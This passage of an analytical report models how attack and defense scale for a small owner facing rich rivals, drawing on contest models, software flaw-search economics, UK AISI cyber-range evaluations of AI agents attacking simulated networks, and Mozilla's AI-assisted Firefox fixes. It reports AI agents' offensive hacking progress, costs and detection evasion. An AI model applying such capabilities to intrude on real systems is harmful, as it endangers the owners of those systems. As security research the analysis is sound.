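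As attack gets easier, a minority owner's welfare most likely keeps falling, without the recovery shown on the right. That recovery is in the combined welfare of winner and loser, and two identical states have equal chances of being either, whereas an owner facing a rival 20 times as rich would usually lose. The first table in this section shows this decline for a pure defender, whose spending peaks at a k of 2 but whose remaining wealth falls throughout, from 93% to 12.5%.

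In the model, war can also break out when neither side wants it. When attack has the advantage, a state that would rather stay at peace will still strike if it expects the other to strike. An expensive peace can also become a reason for war, because the winner can stop paying for arms. The paper's example is German military spending, which rose from 1% of national income in 1933 to 20% in 1938 and became very hard to sustain, although Hitler had armed for conquest from the start. A small owner who buys only fortifications gives a rival little reason of either kind to attack, because the rival has no strike to preempt and would save nothing on its own defense by eliminating the owner.

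All these models assume that both sides know k. Trager and his coauthors warn that governments have often overestimated how well attack would work, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. An owner who spends exactly enough to deter a well-informed attacker can still be attacked by one who overestimates the chance of success.

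## How the balance moves when both sides spend more

Most of the models so far hold the cost ratio k fixed, however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe let it vary and asked how an attacker's prospects change when both budgets grow in proportion, which is roughly what a minority owner faces if growth enriches everyone. In two of the cases they modeled, a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, more spending by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

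### Two ways to track the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe use two measures to track the balance. Both start from a contest success function F(A, D), where A is again the attacker's spending and D is the defender's.

The first measure, ratio-for-success, is the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a fixed level of success. This is 1/k, recalculated at every level of defense. The second, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's expected success as both budgets grow in a fixed ratio.

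- Ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)
- Success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

S* is the chosen level of success, and R* is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. Growth favors attack if a measure rises with D, and defense if it falls. The two measures usually rise or fall together.

A and D can stand for dollars, for capabilities such as armored divisions, or for what each side gives up by spending. The choice of measure matters to a minority owner, because the same $40 million is 4% of a $1 billion fortune but 0.4% of a rival's $10 billion.

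### Filling a front line

In the invasion model, the defender guards a border with N possible points of attack. It doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as it usefully can into one point, then the next, until it runs out. To break through at a point, it needs more than B times the defender's strength there, because troops advancing in the open are more exposed than troops behind cover. By an old rule of thumb, B is 3. The model also limits the force at each point to M, since troops packed more densely obstruct each other and are easier targets for artillery.

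The attacker's success is the size of the force that gets through:

E[S] = sum over all points of max(0, Aᵢ − B · min(M, D/N))

where Aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. With Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustrative values (10 points, a B of 2 and an M of 1), the formula gives these results.

| Defender's force | Force that gets through if the attacker's army is equal | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through | That force per unit of defense (k) |
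|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | No force is enough | Infinite |

Although the attacker needs the same 2-to-1 advantage at every point, k falls below 1 and then rises without limit as both sides add forces. When forces are small, the attacker can concentrate its units at one point of a thinly defended line. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker needs more than one unit at a single point to break through. Only one unit fits there, so the attack fails whether the attacker has 5 units or 500.

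The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the early part of the curve. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, so the German army had to spread out over many plausible sites. The Allies still took heavier casualties than the defenders, and on Sword Beach their forces were congested, which suggests that concentrating them further would have helped little. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger forces on both sides would have let the Germans defend each plausible site more easily. This is speculation, but a much more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and others, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that growing forces help first the attacker and then the defender.

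### Finding every flaw first

In the software model, the defender's systems contain N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, and one unit of effort buys one discovery. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a zero-day, which the attacker can use. If both sides have found it, it is worthless to the attacker because the defender patches it. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

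The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction of flaws the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to 10 flaws. Its last two columns show the chance that an equally funded attacker holds at least one zero-day and the chance that it holds at least four.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days, equal attacker | Zero-days, attacker with ten times the effort | Chance of at least one, equal attacker | Chance of at least four, equal attacker |
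|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 7 | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 99.6% | 10% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 | 99% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If both sides search equally hard, the number of unpatched flaws the attacker finds peaks at 2.5, when each side finds half the flaws. Up to that point, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because two random searches rarely find the same flaws and so more flaws are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Beyond that point, the defender approaches defensive saturation, and the attacker has fewer and fewer unpatched flaws left to find.

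An attacker with ten times the defender's effort finds every flaw in all these rows, so a hundred times the effort would find nothing more. A saturated defender is therefore safe however rich the attacker is. A half-saturated defender still leaves five flaws open to any attacker able to search fully.

How much it helps to close only some flaws depends on how many an attack needs. If one is enough, an attacker with the same funding as the owner is as likely to have a usable flaw when the owner has closed nine out of ten as when the owner has closed one. But some attacks need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack needs any four of the ten flaws, the owner can prevent it by closing seven.

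The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because a flaw the defender finds is unlikely to be one an attacker already has. In the model, his argument holds when each side finds 1 flaw in 10, but not when the defender finds nearly all of them.

### When saturation is possible

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize both models. In their version, an attack surface consists of separate points, each side's spending buys some coverage of them, and the outcomes at all the points add up to the outcome of the attack. Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, where increased spending by both sides favors offense at first and defense later, though this pattern can also arise without them.

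| Condition | What it requires | Missiles fired at a ship | Drone swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | Full coverage of a point stops the attack there | Met | Likely |
| Defensive saturation | With enough spending, the defender fully covers every point | Doubtful | Undecided |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower spending, the attacker gets well past the defender at one point or more | Met | Likely |
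| Aggregative success | The attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere | Met | Likely |

The first, second and fourth conditions guarantee that attacks fail when spending is high enough. The third and fourth guarantee that attacks achieve something at lower spending. The invasion and software models meet all four conditions.

Missile defense probably fails on saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a textbook model in which each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability Q. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

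Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

With P at 0.8, Q at 1 and two interceptors per missile, each missile has a 4% chance of hitting. If both sides grow tenfold, from 100 missiles and 200 interceptors to 1,000 and 2,000, that chance stays the same, but the average number of hits rises from 4 to 40, and the ship doesn't get ten times harder to sink. Against 1,000 missiles, three interceptors per missile would let 8 through on average and four would let 1.6 through, so holding the number of hits at 4 would take between 3,000 and 4,000 interceptors.

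A defender could escape this only by surrounding the ship with enough interceptors to block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another.

An owner can instead spread its assets out. If it grows from one site to ten, 40 hits spread evenly are still 4 per site. But the attacker can fire all 1,000 missiles at one site. If only that site's 200 interceptors are in range, they engage 200 missiles and stop 160, so 840 get through. Dispersal helps most if the sites can cover one another, or if the attacker has to destroy all of them to gain anything.

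Defending drones, like interceptor missiles, have to destroy attackers before they reach the target. Unlike interceptors, they could hover in one region, coordinate closely enough not to collide, and take on several attackers one after another. With enough of them, an owner might fill the air around a site in a way that interceptor missiles cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this plausible but far from certain in 2019, when armed swarms were still speculative. Their reasoning also applies only if drones are the main defense, because if guns shoot down most of the attackers, the number of defending drones has little effect on the outcome.

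Local defense superiority does not hold for bribing staff, the earlier example of an attack that improves with the attacker's budget, because no fixed amount of defensive spending fully protects against it.

### One round or many

In these models, both sides commit everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. More rounds could matter a good deal to a small owner, and the effect could be opposite for soldiers and software.

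Suppose the attacker can keep sending troops to the same point, and the defender can keep moving reserves there. Soldiers lost fighting off one wave can't meet the next, so the outcome depends on the total size of each army. At a B of 2, a defender with 5 units can wear down at most 10. It still holds against an army of equal size, so growth can still favor the defender when the two sides are equal. But it loses to an attacker with 500 units, which it could stop in the one-round model.

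Extra rounds help the software defender because a patch doesn't wear out. Suppose the owner with $1 billion has 1,000 flaws that cost $40,000 each to find and fix, or $40 million in total. The owner's annual defense budget starts at $10 million and grows by 7% a year, so it can't cover all the fixes in a single round until year 21. If patches last and no new flaws appear, the owner can spread the work over several rounds and finish with four annual budgets. The owner still has to survive those years, because a rival with $100 million can find every flaw that hasn't yet been fixed.

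That calculation assumes the owner never pays to find the same flaw twice. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how many tries it takes to find all N flaws if each try hits one at random, including those already fixed. The average is N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). For 1,000 flaws, this is about 7,500 tries, which would cost the owner $300 million, or 17 annual budgets.

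Saturation takes fewer tries when each repair fixes a whole family of flaws. If the 1,000 flaws belong to 100 families of equal size, random search needs only about 520 tries. At the same price per try, that costs $21 million, or about two annual budgets. Whether this owner can reach saturation soon may therefore depend less on its wealth than on how many flaws each repair fixes.

### When new flaws keep arriving

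The assumption that no new flaws appear matters most. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that real systems rarely stay the same. Owners add features, suppliers change the underlying code, new staff arrive, and even security fixes can introduce flaws.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually close every flaw in a finite set if each open flaw keeps some minimum chance of discovery and repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing without limit, the defender still eventually closes each particular flaw, but there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. A patient attacker can keep looking for whatever is still open.

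Each new flaw also starts a new race. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker finds it first with probability

attacker's search rate / (attacker's search rate + defender's search rate)

This is the ratio form of the contest success function with an exponent of 1. The owner loses 91% of these races against a rival that searches ten times as fast, and 95% against one that searches twenty times as fast. If both sides double their effort, these odds stay the same. New flaws therefore make the owner depend on its relative share again, even if it has closed all the old ones.

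Absolute spending still limits the damage in two ways. An owner can search its software for flaws before release, when outsiders may not be able to examine it, so it can treat checking each new version as a task of fixed size. Google did something like this when it used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine and had it fixed before release. An owner can also repair a compromised system faster. If everyone's rates rise tenfold, the rival wins just as many races but holds each system for a tenth as long. The shorter intrusions help if the harm builds up over time, as when an intruder uses stolen computing power, but not if the attacker needs only a minute to copy a secret.

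Fast repair also deters profit-seekers. In the same model, an attacker who wants a profit gives up once

defender's search rate × defender's repair rate ≥ v · r / c

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside, r is the search speed that a unit of effort buys, and c is the price of that unit. The attacker's wealth does not appear. If the holding grows 5.4-fold and v grows with it, the product must grow 5.4-fold too, but the owner can manage that by raising each rate 2.3-fold. If faster searching and repair cost proportionally more, the cost of deterrence per flaw falls as a fraction of wealth. This is more favorable than the earlier break-even condition, under which the fraction stayed the same, though more flaws would eat into the gain. It does nothing against a rival who doesn't mind losing money.

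If everyone gets faster tools, successful attacks may become more frequent. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) treat open flaws as a queue that shrinks when someone patches or exploits one. When they sped up the arrival of flaws, patching and attacks fourfold, the backlog stayed the same size, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When patching did not speed up, successful attacks rose to 13.23.

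These figures can't be exactly right. In the starting case, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch at most 2.5, so in a steady state attackers must exploit at least 2.5. The fourfold rise still holds, because multiplying every rate by four is the same as running the process four times as fast. But that rise depends on flaws arriving four times as often too. If AI speeds up patching more than it speeds up the writing of flawed code, the backlog shrinks.

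*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers can grow while a flaw stays open. In one version of the model, the total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the rate at which it patches them. In a numerical example where AI speeds up both attack and defense, patching keeps pace but discovery does not, so the number of exploits grows without limit. An owner who spends only on faster patching could therefore end up worse off than before.

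### When both sides find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are statistically independent. They report that correlated discoveries would favor the defender, and suggest that the two sides might find more of the same flaws if they used highly optimized AI tools than if people did the searching.

Correlation between the flaws each side finds protects a small owner against attackers of similar means, but not against one rich enough to find every flaw. Suppose the two sides' tools find the ten flaws in exactly the same order. An attacker with equal effort then gets no zero-days at any level of spending, instead of up to 2.5. But an attacker who can find all ten still gets nine against a defender who has found one, and five against a defender who has found five, as before.

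*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) examines a different kind of correlation, which is whether signs of an attack on one of the owner's systems help the owner detect attacks on the others. If they don't, a fixed amount of defense protects each system less as the number of systems grows. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a breach without AI defense. In Bono's formula, an amount of defense that cuts this to 1.1% on one system would cut it only to 5.5% on each of ten systems, or 9.3% on each of a hundred, if the owner divided it evenly. If warnings from each system fully help protect all the others, the number of systems no longer affects how well each one is protected.

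Bono's model also gives less reason for optimism about saturation, because the chance of a breach never reaches zero and attackers learn to get around whatever defenses the owner deploys. This is an assumption built into the formula, not a finding about real systems. It fits defenses that detect intruders better than it fits patches, because an attacker can learn to evade an alarm but can't exploit a flaw that has been removed.

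### What a small owner can take from the models

Growth helps the attacker only while the attacker is still finding more flaws, so this early phase may already be over for a minority owner with a much richer rival. In the running example, the rival starts with $100 million for attack, and finding all the flaws costs $40 million. The rival can already find every flaw, so each further dollar spent on defense reduces the number it can use. An owner whose rivals are about equally rich has more to fear from growth in the middle of the curve.

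A small owner can also share the search with others. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching the software as the defender. If ten owners can each find one of the ten flaws, they can patch all ten by dividing up the search. If they instead search separately and share what they find, some will find the same flaws, leaving about 3.5 unpatched on average. An owner who uses common software can therefore benefit from other people's spending, perhaps even the rival's, if the rival relies on the same software. An owner who uses custom software has to pay for the whole search.

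An owner who buys defenses individually may only divert attackers to other owners. Bono argues, without a formal derivation, that this leads owners to spend too much on private defense and too little on sharing warnings. Being harder to attack than other owners may be enough to protect against a thief, but not against a rival who wants a particular owner's data center.

Better search tools can help or harm an owner, depending on how many flaws the owner could already find. Suppose a system has ten flaws, the owner and attacker have equal funding, and AI makes both ten times as productive at searching. If the owner could find one flaw before, they can now find all ten, and the average number the attacker can exploit falls from 0.9 to zero. If the owner could find only half a flaw on average, they can now find five, and the attacker's average rises from about 0.5 to 2.5. Murphy and Stone point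 out that many companies barely invest in security. Giving both sides better tools mostly helps the attackers of those companies.

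## What more computing power buys in finding software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed in their software model that one unit of effort finds one flaw. When an AI model does the searching, effort is mostly computing power, and during 2026 several groups measured how much results improve with more of it. A minority owner needs to know whether a rival who can buy 20 times as much computing power finds 20 times as many flaws, a few more, or only flaws the owner could also find.

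### How a model searches

An AI model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its token budget is the number of tokens it may process on one task. To search for flaws, the model works as an agent, meaning it can run programs, see the results and choose its next step. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, by the security company depthfirst, describes such an agent. The agent works out where data from outsiders enters a program, follows that data through the code, and guesses where the program might mishandle it. It then tests each guess by running the program, so it can discard most wrong guesses without a person's help.

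More computing power helps an AI agent find software flaws by allowing longer runs and more of them. A longer run gives the agent time to recover from mistakes and combine things it learned at different points. Separate runs try different guesses, because a model's choices are partly random.

Until late 2025, extra computing power didn't help much. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many earlier models lost track of their progress and soon stopped improving. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The institute gave models up to 50 million tokens for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10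 million to 50 million tokens. An average run cost around $10.

### Breaking into simulated networks

To test longer attacks, AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

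*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, using budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, progress increased by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau observed, and required no special skill from the person running the model. At 10 million tokens, the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

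AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens. Each doubling of its budget added nearly 2 steps. On that trend, a rival with 20 times the owner's budget would get about 8 steps further into a network than the owner would when testing it. If both budgets grew tenfold, the rival would still be about 8 steps ahead. The owner would begin to catch up only once the rival had completed every step.

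A better model improved results as much as using far more tokens would have. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range. Opus 4.6 would have needed about nine times as many tokens to reach that average, assuming its trend continued that far.

| Model | Range | AISI's report (2026) | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
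| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 |

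The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. February's best models had averaged fewer than 2 of those steps. Small differences mean little because each model had only ten runs. The Decoder reported an earlier AISI result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

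Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. The fastest run cost about $50.

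This range still had no people or AI system responding to intrusions, though it ran automated protection software. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse. Vishal Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

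Stealth seems to be improving more slowly than the ability to break in. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded on 52% of the company's tests of evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, even though Astra was well ahead on most other tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that agents left warning signals when they faced defenses. Owners who pay someone to watch their network may therefore be harder to rob than the completion rates suggest.

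### Breunig's spending race

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) argued from AISI's April results that security had become a spending race. If models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays, a defender has to spend more tokens finding them than attackers will. Attackers who want a profit will spend up to the market value of an exploit (a working way to use a flaw), so the defender has to spend more than that. Cheaper tokens don't help, because attackers can buy them too. Breunig compared this to proof-of-work cryptocurrencies, in which success depends on raw computing work.

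Bitcoin has a cost ratio k near 1. If software does too, the rival in the running example would win easily, since it starts with ten times the owner's budget.

As a partial remedy, Breunig proposes that companies share the search for flaws by relying on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. He concedes that a flaw in widely used code is worth more to attackers, so they will spend more looking for one. For a company's own code, he expects a new stage after writing and review, in which agents search for flaws until the budget runs out.

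Breunig's price for one attempt on The Last Ones, $12,500 or $125 per million tokens, is probably much too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. Mythos Preview may have been expensive, but Breunig also seems to have priced every token at one high rate. Agents use most of their tokens rereading earlier text, for which providers usually charge far less than for new output.

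The argument is about who spends more, so a lower price doesn't refute it. A better objection is that outspending the attacker doesn't guarantee safety and isn't always necessary. In the earlier example with ten flaws, a defender who found nine could still lose to an attacker who found only five, if those five included the one the defender missed. A defender who found all ten was safe from any attacker. Breunig's rule holds only if findable flaws never run out.

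### Sanfilippo's reply

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks that any given model eventually runs out of flaws it can find. Each run takes a somewhat different path through the code, but he argues that with enough runs, every path that matters has been covered. After that, the limit is the model's ability to understand the code. He contrasts this with proof of work, in which a computer looks for a number that passes a mathematical test and will always find one with enough tries.

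His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when several mistakes combine. He says weak models sometimes report one of the mistakes because it resembles a familiar kind of bug, without recognizing how it matters. Somewhat stronger models make fewer false reports, so they report nothing. Only a model as strong as Mythos understands the combination, and a weaker one would not, however many tokens it used. He concludes that the advantage will go to whoever gets better models sooner.

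The dispute comes down to the chance that a single run finds a particular flaw. If that chance is p, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds the flaw is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses AISI's price of $85 a run.

| Chance that one run finds the flaw | Runs for a 90% chance of finding it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | $1,900 |
| 1% | 230 | $20,000 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | $2 million |
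| 0 | No number is enough | No sum is enough |

Breunig's argument works if most of the remaining flaws have a small chance of being discovered. Sanfilippo claims that a weak model has no chance of finding a subtle flaw.

Suppose the owner and the rival use the same model to search a single system, and spend their entire starting budgets of $10 million and $100 million on it. The owner will probably find any flaw that turns up at least once in 50,000 runs, and the rival any flaw that turns up at least once in 500,000. The rival's extra money helps only with flaws between those two limits. If both budgets grow tenfold, the limits move to one in 500,000 and one in 5 million. The range between them then covers rarer flaws, but it still spans a factor of ten because the rival still has ten times the owner's budget.

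According to Breunig, the richer side keeps its advantage because it can always find flaws that the poorer side can't, however much both spend. If Sanfilippo is right, enough searching eventually finds every flaw the model can find, so absolute wealth protects an owner who can afford that much searching against any rival with the same model.

However, the owner may have no protection against a rival with a better model. That model may find flaws that the owner's model has no chance of finding, no matter how much the owner spends. The search also starts over with each new model, so an owner who gets it several months late is exposed until then. This delay could happen even if no richer rival outbids the owner, since developers sometimes restrict their strongest models, as OpenAI did with Astra, according to Fortune (2026).

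### Evidence that would separate the two views

A direct test would give a weaker model hundreds or thousands of times the budget of a stronger one and have both search real software whose flaws nobody knows in advance. If the weaker model eventually found the same flaws, money could substitute for model quality. If it stopped finding new ones while the stronger model kept finding more, Sanfilippo would be right.

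The results so far tend to support Sanfilippo. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy, while the Astra models finished it in every completed run. Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Assuming the same price per token, Astra's successful runs also cost much less than Sol's. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a stall may come from trouble with long tasks rather than a lack of hacking ability.

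None of these results shows that p is exactly zero. A model with a 22% chance of success would fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so it would take hundreds of failures to establish that a model's chance is tiny.

The lack of a plateau gives Breunig some support, but the test of seven models covered only a tenfold range of budgets. When each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, each further gain costs twice as much as the last. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success falls at first as budgets grow and then rises, perhaps because more of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. It also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a rich owner with an old model may get little for the money.

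AISLE, a security company, disagrees with both views and argues that the system built around the models matters more than the size of any one model. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported that a small open-weight model matched Mythos on Anthropic's best-known findings in FreeBSD, another operating system, at 1/600th of the price. AISLE sells the kind of system it recommends, so its claim needs independent checking. The comparison would be most convincing if the small model searched all of the code without hints and the testers counted its false alarms.

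### The price of a flaw

Several companies have searched for flaws in FFmpeg, a free program of about 1.5 million lines that browsers and streaming services use to process video. Google's Big Sleep team disclosed 13 flaws, and Anthropic scanned the program with Mythos. The company depthfirst then ran its own agent, without access to Mythos, and found 21 more. It says this cost about $1,000, or $48 per flaw, and that Anthropic's scan cost ten times as much. The $1,000 covers only computing, not the work of building the agent.

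This complicates Sanfilippo's view, since a company without the strongest model found flaws that earlier searches had missed. More flaws remained after that. AISLE has reported 21 issues in FFmpeg, and none of the six for which it lists public identifiers appears on depthfirst's list. Some flaws were also new. Of those depthfirst found, one dated from 2003, but four had entered the code in 2025.

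The $48 is an average, and the next flaw may cost far more. If each further doubling of the total spent on FFmpeg turned up five more flaws, the first five would cost $200 each and the next five $400 each. By the tenth doubling, each flaw would cost about $102,000, and total spending would have passed $1 million. An owner with a $10 million defense budget could spend that much on one important program, but not on hundreds.

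Many flaws are also of little use to an attacker. Of the 21 flaws AISLE found, it judged that three might let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Attackers may therefore have to pay for several flaws to get one they can use, whereas a cautious owner will want to fix them all.

In an earlier example, the owner had 1,000 flaws that cost $10,000 each to find and fix. At $48 each, finding them all would cost only $48,000 of the $10 million total, and nearly all the rest would go to repairs. Cheaper search would therefore save the owner very little. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* likewise says that fixing software flaws in general is still expensive, even though finding them has become cheap.

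## Whether defenders can find and fix the flaws first

Searching for flaws cheaply helps an owner only if somebody also fixes them faster than new ones arrive. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who searches hard enough eventually has nothing left to fix. In April 2026 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, said that this was becoming achievable for its own software. The number of flaws it has fixed since then is a rough test of that claim.

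### Firefox's 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws a month in 2025, according to a chart that Simon Willison transcribed in a blog post (Willison, 2026). It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. At the average rate for 2025, fixing 423 flaws would have taken about 20 months.

The rise began when Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The reports included 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*.

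Mozilla then built its own search system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The system runs many copies of a model in parallel, each assigned to a particular file. Mozilla tells each copy that its file contains a bug and asks for a test that triggers it. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is, and write and release the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to this work.

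When Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, it could put the model straight into this system. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. AI models in Mozilla's own system therefore found about four fifths of the total.

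"The defects are finite," Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, and it expected defenders to be able to find them all. It had previously considered this unrealistic and had tried to make attacks so expensive that only someone with an almost unlimited budget could afford one. That policy protects a minority owner against ordinary thieves, but does little against a rival with $108 billion.

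Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find. An attacker could spend months of expert work to find just one. If a model can find everything an expert can, the defender can search all the code cheaply. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't, and none that was beyond an elite human researcher. It doubted that later models would discover entirely new kinds, because people had designed Firefox in separate parts that they could understand.

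### How much the 271 flaws mattered

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Many of his readers were more skeptical. One pointed out that Mozilla credited Claude with only three flaws in the release notes for Firefox 150. Mozilla says it combined most of the flaws found by its own staff into three large groups, which together contained 316 bugs. The three separate credits were for flaws Anthropic had reported earlier.

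Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, but it generally doesn't build a working attack to check whether a flaw can be exploited. It treats certain kinds of memory error as dangerous because someone might be able to exploit them with enough effort. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, but it means we can't treat the 180 as a count of flaws that an ordinary attacker could use to take over a computer.

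Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what malicious code can reach, so an attacker typically needs one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape from it. If Firefox had 30 usable flaws of the first kind and 10 of the second, an attacker could pair them in 300 ways. Fixing all 10 of the second kind would eliminate every pair, even with the other 30 flaws still open. An owner can therefore get much of the benefit of saturation by fixing every flaw in one layer, as long as attackers have no route around it.

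A third reader, Clive Robinson, thought 271 was a low count because it came from a first pass and later runs would probably find more. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

### The counts since April

If Mozilla had found nearly all the flaws in April, the number of fixes should have fallen soon afterwards. The published counts are hard to compare because Mozilla changed how it lists flaws. Mozilla (2026) listed 63 entries for Firefox 153, three of them groups of an unstated number of bugs. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 154 (2026) has 58 entries, including four groups. By October, Mozilla was giving each memory flaw it found internally its own entry (*Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026).

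| Release | Date in 2026 | Published count | Internal finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All April releases | April | 423 | Counted one by one |
| Firefox 153 | July 21 | 63 | Mostly in groups |
| Firefox 154 | August 18 | 58 | Mostly in groups |
| Firefox 159 | October 27 | 167 | Counted one by one |
| Firefox 160 | November 10 | 100 or more | Counted one by one |
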